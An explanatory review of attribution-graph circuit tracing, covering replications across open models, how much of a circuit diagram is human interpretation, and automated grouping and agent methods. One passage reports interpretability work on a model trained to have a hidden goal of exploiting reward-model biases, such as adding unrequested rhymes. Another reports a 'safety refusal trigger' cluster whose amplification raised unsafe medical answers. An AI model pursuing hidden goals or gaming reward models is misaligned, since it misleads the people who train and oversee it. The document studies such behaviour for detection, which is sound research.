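Qwen-3 also showed hints of planning over short phrases. In some couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when the researchers used such features to steer ordinary prose, only about 10% of outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model contained the target word, stayed coherent and led up to the word naturally.

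Open models often prepare a rhyme sound in advance, but none of these four studies clearly reproduced Claude's whole-word plan at the line break. The obvious next step is to draw attribution graphs for Gemma-3 (27B), since ready-made transcoders now exist for it and researchers using two other methods have already found that the line break matters in that model. If the graphs showed whole-word features at the line break, they would closely match the Claude result.

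### The joint replication

The joint August 2025 post by Lindsey and colleagues covers more behaviours in less depth. In it, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report that reimplementations of the method reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret others. One example is the graph for the Gemma version of the Dallas question.

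Another is a Gemma graph for a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). In the original study, Lindsey and colleagues compared this question in English, French and Chinese, and found that Claude answered all three with similar circuits. The groups these circuits shared contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Even within one model, circuits that look the same as diagrams can differ in most of their displayed features.

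The post also reports findings that are not in the original papers. Llama-3.2 (1B) has features that track where a clause ends, and uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause. Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

The graphs suggest that models find a word that rhymes with "bent" by combining features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The contributors are unsure whether the model works this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several. Hanna and Ameisen later saw something similar in Qwen-3, which has separate features for the vowel and final consonant of "-ayed". This agreement doesn't settle the question, because both observations come from transcoders, which could introduce the same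 error in each model.

Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath write in the post that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and they want more researchers to put them to practical use. The contributors do not openly disagree about the method's value, but Nanda and Lindsey ask which applications need the detail of an attribution graph. They list alternatives that might produce hypotheses with more or less effort, such as automated probes, careful observation of behaviour, or asking a language model to guess the mechanism. They suggest measuring how long researchers take to reach a correct explanation of a new behaviour with each tool, but the post does not include this comparison.

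### A circuit that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task whose mechanism had already been studied. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien used many prompts and targeted experiments to trace this ability to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

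Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. They took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. Then they varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible answer, as the 2023 study had done for neurons.

The graph led them to relevant features without the earlier study's labour. Several of the most influential features promote large numbers and are most active in text just before a larger number. But the details differ from the neurons:

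- One top feature promotes late years almost regardless of the starting year. It would support 62 after 90, which is wrong.
- Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11, so they resemble entries in a lookup table more than a general comparison.
- One promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs, yet ranks 14th of 137 features by influence.
- One promotes even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active between contrasting words, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

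Goodfire describes this as a successful replication with a "somewhat less clean" picture than the original. The researchers picked the clearest and most interesting features by hand and set no threshold for a match, so "successful" here means that the features are recognisably similar. They also formed no supernodes, so the test supports the tool's ability to find relevant parts but not the practice of grouping them into an explanation.

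The number of prompts may explain much of the difference. The 2023 study combined evidence from many starting years, which favours neurons that help with all of them. A graph for 1711 alone favours any feature that helps with 11, even if it would be inactive for 1745. Goodfire suggests that combining scores over several prompts might remove the distracting features and reveal a circuit closer to the earlier one.

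## How much of the explanation is human interpretation?

Goodfire's researchers chose by hand which features to show, and a supernode diagram depends on many more such choices. A step in making the diagram counts as computed if anyone who runs the program with the same settings gets the same result. It counts as selected if a person picks one of several options and could state the choice exactly. It counts as interpreted if a person decides what something means or what belongs together, and another person could reasonably decide differently.

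All three occur in the acronym example of Ameisen and colleagues, in which the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG":

| Step | On the acronym prompt | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An invented name that stops after "(N" | Selected |
| Target | The token for "DAG" | Selected |
| Full graph | Active features and the edges between them | Computed |
| Pruning | The most influential nodes and edges | Computed, from selected thresholds |
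| Pins | The features to include in the subgraph | Selected |
| Labels | Names such as "say DA_" | Interpreted |
| Groups | Three "Digital" features in one box | Interpreted |
| Edges between groups | Combined edge weights | Computed, from interpreted groups |
| Omissions | Features that seem unimportant to the explanation | Selected, from an interpretation |
| Story | Each word supplies a letter, and the model combines them | Interpreted |

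The prompt already contains the "N", so the graph can explain only the other three letters. The target token is "dag" in lower case, because this model marks capitals with a separate token. The researchers write it in capitals to make the diagram easier to read.

Omissions can matter more. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues left out a direct path from the token "B" and a "say B" feature for simplicity. In the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it. They suspect, but are unsure, that such features regulate the model's confidence. This feature has no obvious place in a diagram of how the model arrives at "Austin".

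The explanation also depends on which paths the researchers choose to emphasise. The same graph has direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, alongside the path through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues mention both but focus on the two-step path, which is the more interesting finding. Someone who wanted to show that the model had memorised the answer could have focused on the direct connections instead.

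People also use only a small part of the graph. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs for Gemma-2 (2B) that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. The annotators had placed an average of 34 features per graph in six or seven groups. Patel and colleagues' own graphs for the same prompts had around 585 features after pruning, about 17 times as many.

### One investigation from start to finish

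Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025), a set of informal research notes, includes a short investigation by Isaac Kauvar that began with a puzzling behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When told to act as a preschool student, the model said it did not know the square root of 27 and asked to play with blocks. It answered correctly without this instruction or when told to act as a graduate student.

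Kauvar used attribution graphs to propose a subcircuit behind the refusal. In this account, "preschool student" activates features for preschool-age children, which lead to features for role-playing as a child. These strengthen "I don't know" features, even though the model can normally answer the question.

A program computed the connections, but Kauvar chose the persona and the question, and the account depends on his labels. For example, he notes that the model gets from "preschool student" to the idea of a young child, although the prompt never mentions an age or the word "child". This is an inference only if the feature represents young children. If the feature responds to any text about preschools, the model may only have recognised a word.

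Steering gave evidence that depends less on the labels. Kauvar strengthened one of the child-related features at every position while asking the model "How old are you?" The model replied that it was five years old instead of explaining that it was an AI. This supports the label, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed circuit, because the question was different and did not involve "I don't know" features. A more direct test would be to suppress the child-related features on the original question and check whether the model gives the square root.

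A comparison with an easier question tests the circuit better. Kauvar found a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved". It was active on the square root of 27 for both the preschool and graduate personas, but inactive on the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answered. When he strengthened the feature on the easier question, the preschool persona became more likely to refuse. So refusal seems to depend on both the persona and the problem's difficulty.

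Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Kauvar's investigation fits that description because it produced a specific idea to test on other personas and questions but did not establish how personas work in general.

### Hours of work and rate of success

Patel and colleagues write that fully annotating an attribution graph can take one to two researcher-hours, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt. Both cite Lindsey and colleagues, but the original estimate is for understanding a graph, not for labeling and grouping everything in it. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours". Their estimate applies only when the method works, and testing the explanation can take longer.

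The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, though Lindsey and colleagues say this rate is hard to quantify. If every failed prompt took as long as a successful one, each insight would take four to eight hours. If researchers gave up on failures after ten minutes, it would take about one and a half to two and a half hours. The actual time depends on how quickly an analyst can recognise a graph that won't yield insight.

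The success rate also measures the researchers' satisfaction, not accuracy. A graph can suggest a neat explanation that is wrong, or accurately show a mechanism too complicated to summarise. Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming they are typical.

Preparing the evidence can also take a lot of computing time for other kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that computing one graph for a question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100 processor. Collecting examples for the graph's roughly 1,000 features took 20 processor-hours. Experts then grouped the features by hand.

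### What the original papers did not measure

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score either the coherence of their groups or the sufficiency of their final subgraphs.

Readers can open each feature in a group and check whether it fits the group's name. But they see the name first, which may influence how they read an ambiguous feature. They are also unlikely to notice that a feature is missing from the group, because they would have to search the rest of the graph to find it.

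Omitting the "boring" but necessary parts of a graph can greatly reduce a subgraph's sufficiency, which is how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. Lindsey and colleagues say that these parts usually make up a large fraction of the active features and edges. On an addition prompt, for example, many features make the model more likely to output a number but do not explain why it outputs that particular number.

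Calling a part "boring" is itself an interpretation, unless there is a rule for what counts as routine.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features active on all of them. Features for "this is a math problem" would then drop out of every addition graph without anyone judging them. But the rule could also remove important features. Every question about a state capital might activate "say a capital" features, which are central to the Dallas explanation.

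Researchers outside Anthropic have also found this kind of evaluation difficult. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* says that the human effort involved makes quantitative evaluation hard. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right parts of a model, while explanations of those parts remain "widely understudied".

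### Labelling errors in addition

Addition is one of the few cases where researchers could check their labels thoroughly. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted the features' activity on all 10,000 sums, they found many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone.

One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In the text examples, the next number ended in 5, so the researchers thought the feature represented a sum ending in 5. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order. If the wrong label were right, the feature would also be active on the other 800, such as 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, where it should be inactive.

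The error also changes the explanation. If an analyst labels this intermediate step "sum ends in 5", the diagram shows the model reaching that digit one step too early and leaves out the lookup that produced it.

The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate a number's size with different degrees of precision. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the text.

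### Why refusal should be harder

Ameisen and colleagues expect these problems to be much worse for the dozens of slightly different features related to refusal. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, and people disagree about which requests are harmful.

An analyst could make a mistake with refusals much like the one with 6 and 9. Harmful requests are often followed by refusals, just as "6 + 9" is followed by a number ending in 5. In typical examples, a feature that detects harmful requests may therefore be active in the same places as one that prepares a refusal. To tell them apart, the analyst would need unusual cases, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

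Short text examples can also leave out what activated a feature. Arora and colleagues tested this on 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found the 20 passages on which each neuron was most active and calculated which earlier tokens had caused the activity. The preceding eight tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a person who looks only at the words near the highlight can miss much of the cause. The test used neurons, so the result may not apply equally to transcoder features.

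Choosing better examples can help researchers interpret a feature, but it can also influence the label they give it. For a graph about a sea otter picture, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* added 30 sea otter images to the examples, which made the researchers more certain about what a feature did. But if all the added images show sea otters, a feature that responds to wet fur or to animals in water will also look like a sea otter feature. Pictures of seals and beavers would be a useful control.

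Lindsey and colleagues used a control of this kind to study a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost exclusively on text about these biases. Lindsey and colleagues then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they formatted the text as a conversation with an AI assistant, but on only one without that format.

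The researchers concluded that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the assistant. The counts alone would also fit a feature with two unrelated meanings, one for the biases and one for the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features gives some support to their interpretation. In one example, it lowered the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem from about 48% to 12%, and adding such a rhyme is one of the behaviours that the biases reward. Suppressing other features that are active in every conversation would show whether the effect is specific to features with this label.

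### Construction or hypothesis?

There is a good case that a supernode diagram is largely the analyst's construction. Arora and colleagues describe all earlier circuit tracing as dependent on "ad-hoc human interpretation", and Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". When Lindsey and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning, they already had a clear guess about the result. They acknowledge that this made the study easier than an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

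Prior knowledge may make it easier to read a familiar story into any graph. An analyst who knows that Dallas is in Texas will look for a "Texas" feature and is likely to find one among hundreds of candidates. The analyst can use only the features and connections in the graph, but has a lot of freedom to choose among them.

Defenders can accept all this and still find the diagrams useful. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. Anthropic's rhyming graphs, for example, were followed by dedicated studies of planning. On this view, analysts may form hypotheses by intuition, as scientists in other fields do, but only if experiments can prove them wrong. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* goes further, calling human annotation the most accurate way to represent a mechanism, but it does not support this with a comparison between annotators.

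The rhyming study is also evidence that the explanations are not purely human constructions, because its result contradicted the researchers' expectation that the model would improvise. Lindsey and colleagues believe they found mechanisms in their graphs that they would not have guessed. They describe this as a subjective judgment, since they did not register their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

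An experiment by Birardi and Paulo shows that people's manual groupings can pick out features that affect the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2 (2B) questions about 49 other states and tried to make it answer "Austin" by activating the human-made groups from a Dallas graph. To suppress the original state's features, they used groups from their automatic method, because nobody had annotated those 49 graphs by hand. They tried different combinations of groups and counted a success if any combination worked.

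| Features activated | Successes out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Human-made groups | 38 |
| The most influential features, without groups | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

If the human choices had been arbitrary, they should have done no better than random features. But the experiment does not show which boundaries between the groups are right, because two different groupings can pass the same test. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method sorted features for the same prompt into eight groups instead of five and succeeded 40 times.

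An experiment supports only the parts of the diagram it tests. Interventions can test whether the "Texas" features affect the answer, and fixing the groups beforehand stops analysts from adjusting them to fit the result. Few experiments test whether "Texas" should be one group or three, or whether the omitted features are unimportant. Those judgments remain interpretation even after a successful intervention.

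### Would two people draw the same diagram?

The most direct way to measure the analyst's contribution would be to give several people the same graph. A literature search found no study that did this, and no user study of attribution-graph explorers.

The closest user study, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), tested a browser interface for two interpretability methods simpler than attribution graphs on 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used it, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used an existing educational tool. The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive. The study suggests that an interface can encourage beginners to explore, but it does not show whether users of attribution graphs reach correct explanations.

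Patel and colleagues show human groupings next to a language model's, which is the closest thing to having a second annotator. Both sets of groupings include a basketball step in the graphs about Michael Jordan. On a prompt about the season after spring, the human annotators made a general group for seasons and times of year, while the language model made one for saying "summer". The human groups were also broader on an analogy about countries and languages. These examples suggest that annotators might agree on the main steps but disagree about how finely to divide them.

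An experiment with human annotators could start with the 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues have already annotated. New annotators would work separately from the unlabelled graphs, without seeing the published versions. At one to two hours per graph, each would need 15 to 30 hours.

The researchers could first measure how many pinned features the annotators have in common, then compare how they group the shared ones. A standard measure for groupings is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of features and corrects for agreement by chance:

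$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{AB} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + n_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of possible pairs, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of pairs that annotators A and B each put in the same group, and $n_{AB}$ is the number that both put in the same group. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

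Suppose one annotator sorts six features into two groups, three for "Texas" and three for "capital". Another makes three groups of two: one for "Texas", one for "capital" and one mixed. Of the 15 possible pairs of features, the first annotator groups six together and the second groups three, with two in common. They also both keep eight pairs apart, so they agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67%. But chance alone would give an average of 1.2 shared pairs, so the adjusted Rand index is only (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) = 0.24, where 4.5 is the average of six and three.

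Researchers could test how much annotators read into a graph by including decoys, in which a program has swapped the feature cards among features in the same layer so that the descriptions no longer match the connections. If annotators still produced convincing diagrams from the decoys, they would be getting much of the explanation from their own expectations.

Finally, each annotator should use their diagram to predict the results of several interventions before anyone runs them. Two diagrams that group features differently might lead to the same correct predictions, and the disagreement would then matter little for predicting interventions. If the predictions differed, the results could show which diagram was more accurate.

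## Can language models do the grouping?

Ameisen and colleagues could not get clustering programs to produce the groups they needed, but three later methods form usable groups automatically. Language models do a different share of the work in each:

| Method | What it compares | What forms the groups | What language models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | How features respond to specially written prompts | Fixed rules | Write the prompts |
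| ADAG | What activates each neuron and which answers it affects | A clustering algorithm | Describe and name the groups |
| Patel and colleagues' pipeline | Written descriptions of features | A language model | Describe, group and name |

### Testing features on new prompts

Because a feature card may not reveal a feature's role on one prompt, Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a few new prompts about the same concepts. They introduced probe prompting in November 2025 and had added large-scale interventions by June 2026. It has five steps:

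1. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital".
2. A language model writes four or five similar test prompts about these concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. A program measures how strongly each feature responds to each word of the test prompts.
4. Fixed rules use these measurements to assign the feature one of four roles.
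5. The program names the feature after a word and merges features that have the same role and name.

The program tries the rules in this order and uses the first that fits:

| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | The feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the test prompts |
| Say X | It is much stronger on function words, such as "is" and "the", than on other words, and is in layer 7 or above |
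| Relationship | Its activity is spread over much of the prompt |
| Broader concept | It peaks on several related content words, or is in one of the earliest layers |

A feature in layer 20 shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it is active on "is", which could have many explanations. In the test prompts it responds to several function words and is strongest on "the" in "the capital city", so the program names it "Say (capital)". The name is approximate because the feature also responds to "is" just before "Austin". It may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

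On the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. The resulting subgraph has a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the human-made one. But the human annotator pinned only 21 features, so the higher score mostly reflects a larger selection.

Birardi and Paulo ran the answer-swapping test from the previous section on four kinds of question. A swap worked if the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer:

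| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a better strength if none worked. When they activated all the groups at the default strength, only 31.5% of the state-capital swaps worked. They also made several attempts with the random features, though fewer, and this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 72 percentage points.

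Activating more groups did not always help. On the questions about books, activating the groups for the book and the author worked in 66.7% of cases, but adding the group for the character reduced the success rate to 5.6%. The character features represent what the model has read in the prompt, which still names the original character.

Some failures showed that the labels were too broad. When the researchers tried to switch the answer from the capital of Vermont to the capital of Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a different city in Kansas. When they activated the "company" features for Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets, the model favoured "Rift", a product name, over the founder's name. These features were related to their labels but didn't represent the fact needed for the swap.

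The human-made Dallas groups did almost as well as the automatic ones with an average of four activated features per attempt instead of about 96. When the researchers kept the human annotator's features but shuffled the group names, no swap worked. The names determine which features the program activates together, so this result supports the annotator's sorting as well as the choice of features.

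Birardi and Paulo tested the method only on two-step factual questions in Gemma-2 (2B), and adjusted the rules using pilot graphs. Moving a threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact thresholds matter little. The number of roles is harder to justify, because standard clustering methods found between 8 and 13 types in the same measurements. The rules also rely on a list of English function words, and gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

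### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues group neurons by what they do in the graph. For each neuron, ADAG calculates an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of prompt token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of candidate answer $j$. The input list shows how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output list shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each answer's logit.

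ADAG then calculates the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, $u$, and of their output lists, $v$. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" ($u = 0.9$), but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it ($v = -0.4$). An ordinary average would give a similarity of 0.25, but the harmonic mean gives 0, so the neurons are unlikely to end up in the same group. This helps prevent groups whose members cancel each other out.

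ADAG averages the similarities over many prompts and then applies spectral clustering, which treats the averages as connection strengths in a network and divides the network where connections are weak. A person chooses the number of clusters. The researchers used 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

In the state-capital clusters, almost no pair of neurons had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with about 10% of pairs when using k-means, a common clustering method. The clusters still overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct clusters.

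Language models then describe each cluster's inputs and outputs. Another model uses each description to predict the cluster's attribution values, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, and the language models' averaged 0.77 and 0.81. However, the language models had 20 attempts per group, and the researchers kept the best-scoring one.

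In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some clusters for the Dallas question had the effects their names suggest. The model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Switching off the "capital city first token" cluster changed the answer to "Texas", as if the model had identified the state but not its capital. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect.

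The names are less reliable than the clusters. The naming model's instructions include an example that labels a cluster "Texas" because it responds to Dallas and promotes Texas, so the similar name in the results is not independent evidence. The published results also give one cluster two names, "not[southern capitals]" and "not[major capitals]", where "not" means the cluster suppresses those answers.

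In addition problems, a cluster's name does not always match its effect. ADAG found clusters that match known arithmetic shortcuts, including one that is active when the sum is even. Switching it off on 18 + 24 brought the odd numbers 41 and 43 into the five most likely answers, which supports its name. But switching off "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, close to the result for most other clusters, while switching off "first operand 86" reduced it to 81.6%, even though neither number in the problem is 86. Switching off or doubling a single cluster never changed the top answer.

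A misleading name could matter more in safety work. Using prompts that sometimes led Llama to give unsafe medical advice, Arora and colleagues doubled the activation of a cluster named "safety refusal trigger". The share of unsafe answers rose from 28% to 66%, although the name suggests it would fall.

### Sorting written descriptions

Patel and colleagues deliberately chose a simpler method. They gave every step to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model:

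1. Describe each feature using five passages on which it is active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sort them into named groups.
3. Go through the remaining features in batches of 50. Add each to an existing group, leave it ungrouped or, rarely, start a new group.
4. Review the result by merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

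At about 5 to 60 cents a graph, this is far cheaper than one to two hours of a researcher's time.

The detailed instructions contain many judgments that a person would otherwise make for each graph. For example, names can have at most five words, and features that suppress a concept must stay separate from features that represent it. GPT-5 mini should usually leave out grammatical features, which makes sense for the Dallas question, but it should keep them when the prompt is about grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to predict "are".

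GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens, so, like a human analyst, it has clues about what explanation to expect. Patel and colleagues instruct it to take group names from the feature descriptions rather than the prompt, but they do not test whether it follows this rule.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. A language model first wrote a description of each group, and a judge model then used it in two tests:

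- Feature detection: pick the group's feature from ten feature descriptions, nine of which belong to ungrouped features in the same graph.
- Text detection: pick the five passages that activate the group's features from ten passages.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
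| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, the automatic groups also scored clearly higher than the human ones on feature detection and about the same on text detection.

### What these scores reward

Feature detection favors GPT-5 mini because the model grouped features by comparing their written descriptions, and the judge in this test also matches written descriptions. The human annotators could also use the graph's connections, which the test doesn't measure. The large gap in feature detection therefore does not mean that GPT-5 mini understands the circuits better than people do. Text detection is fairer because it uses the original passages, and GPT-5 mini and the annotators scored almost equally on it.

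The choice of wrong answers probably helps the pipeline too. When it sorts the whole graph, it groups about 208 features, and those left over tend to be irrelevant. Human annotators group about 34, so their leftovers probably include many features closely related to the ones they chose. A judge will find it harder to pick out a "Texas" feature if another feature on the list also represents Texas.

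A good group made by hand can also fail the test. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' mixed group for Michael Jordan includes a "synergy" feature, and a judge who saw only that feature's description would have no reason to choose it.

Arithmetic has the opposite problem, because the groups score well but explain little. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 prompts involving addition, a task where earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Of the 1,885 groups, 65% were named for things visible in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% for outputting a number. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, were named for a step in the calculation.

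On 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on feature detection, well above the human groups' 66.6% on the other prompts. They scored lower on text detection, at 70%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing important about the computation.

ADAG did better at finding arithmetic patterns, probably because it compared neurons across 10,000 sums. The two studies used different models and units, so this isn't a direct comparison of the methods. But a language model cannot recover a pattern that is missing from the descriptions it reads, and five passages of ordinary text are a poor guide to how a feature behaves during addition.

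The pipeline also doesn't use each feature's layer, token position or edges. Without this information, GPT-5 mini can't separate two copies of one feature at different tokens, as the annotators did in the Dallas graph. It also can't determine whether two similar features support or oppose the answer on a particular prompt, unless their general descriptions show this.

### A hundred questions about capitals

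Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on their 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about countries. For example, a successful graph for "The capital of the country containing Munich is" should include a group for Germany.

The pipeline found the right intermediate group in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two others, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature, but GPT-5 mini did not put it in a group. The remaining graph had no such feature.

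The researchers then steered the intermediate groups. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised the probability. This held whether Gemma-2 (2B) had originally answered the prompt correctly or not. The groups therefore contain features that the model uses, though their boundaries remain untested.

The experiment provides little evidence about false positives. Only one of the 100 graphs lacked the intermediate features, so the pipeline had almost no chance to produce a group that should not exist. A useful control would pair the Dallas prompt with feature descriptions from the Munich graph. If GPT-5 mini still produced a "Texas" group, it would be using its own knowledge of geography.

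### Searching a thousand Wikipedia graphs

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can look through many graphs without deciding in advance what to study. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They kept only passages where Gemma-2 (2B) predicted the right next word with at most 80% confidence, and left out uninformative words such as "the". An earlier version of their study covered 200 graphs.

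After the pipeline annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated each from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs, read those themselves, and found two of them interesting.

In one example, the model predicts the word "Fork" after a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North". The graph has groups for rivers and streams, although the passage never mentions water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning to mention a river. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" often names a river, so those two words alone could activate these features. Researchers could test these explanations by suppressing the river groups and checking whether the model still writes "Fork" and then "River".

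The other passage is about which Academy Award a film won and leads to "Animated". Its graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films, which suggests that the model represents several award categories at once.

Annotating all 1,000 graphs would cost roughly $50 at 5 cents each, so even two promising ideas could be worth the money. But the researchers did not review the 990 rejected graphs, so we don't know how many good ones the search missed. The rating instructions also use examples from Anthropic's published cases, including the hidden "Texas" step, which may bias the ratings toward familiar mechanisms. Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would help check for both problems.

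People still had to define what counts as interesting, read the selected graphs and decide which explanations to pursue. They would also have to design the interventions, since no one has tested either Wikipedia finding with one.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Some newer systems automate part of this work. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that answers questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents follow connections through an attribution graph and can steer features to test an idea. A person supplies written instructions and suitable tools for each new kind of task.

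Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding irrelevant features, uncovering information a model had learned to hide, and changing a model's behaviour through interventions. It matched or beat specialised methods that do not use the graph. This suggests that agents can get useful answers from a graph without first drawing a diagram for a person to read. But because the rival methods have no graph, the comparison covers only the final results, not whether the agents understood the circuit correctly.

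*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* checks explanations more directly, using 84 small transformers whose circuits are known because researchers built them from short programs. An agent called HyVE receives a circuit's attention heads and MLPs and studies them one at a time. It observes each component's activity, proposes a role, writes code for an intervention to test it, and revises the proposal if the test fails. It then describes what the whole circuit does.

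| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder (30B) | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The roles come from a list of five, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The agents therefore learned something about the components, but their detailed descriptions were much less reliable than their choice of role. The stronger models usually formed ideas that fitted their observations. They failed more often at the next stage, where they planned incomplete tests, wrote faulty code or never settled on an answer. Newer models may do better, especially at writing code.

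HyVE also worked on a circuit from a real model, Llama-3-8B, that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These circuits contain a few large components that researchers had already found. An attribution graph can have hundreds of features, so an agent would also have to decide which to study and which to group together.

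To evaluate an agent's explanation of a circuit in a real model, researchers usually compare it with one written by experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an automated system seemed competitive with experts on six known circuits, but that such comparisons can mislead. The expert explanation may be subjective or incomplete, and the language model may have read it during training or guessed it. The Dallas circuit has been public since March 2025, so a language model may have read about it too.

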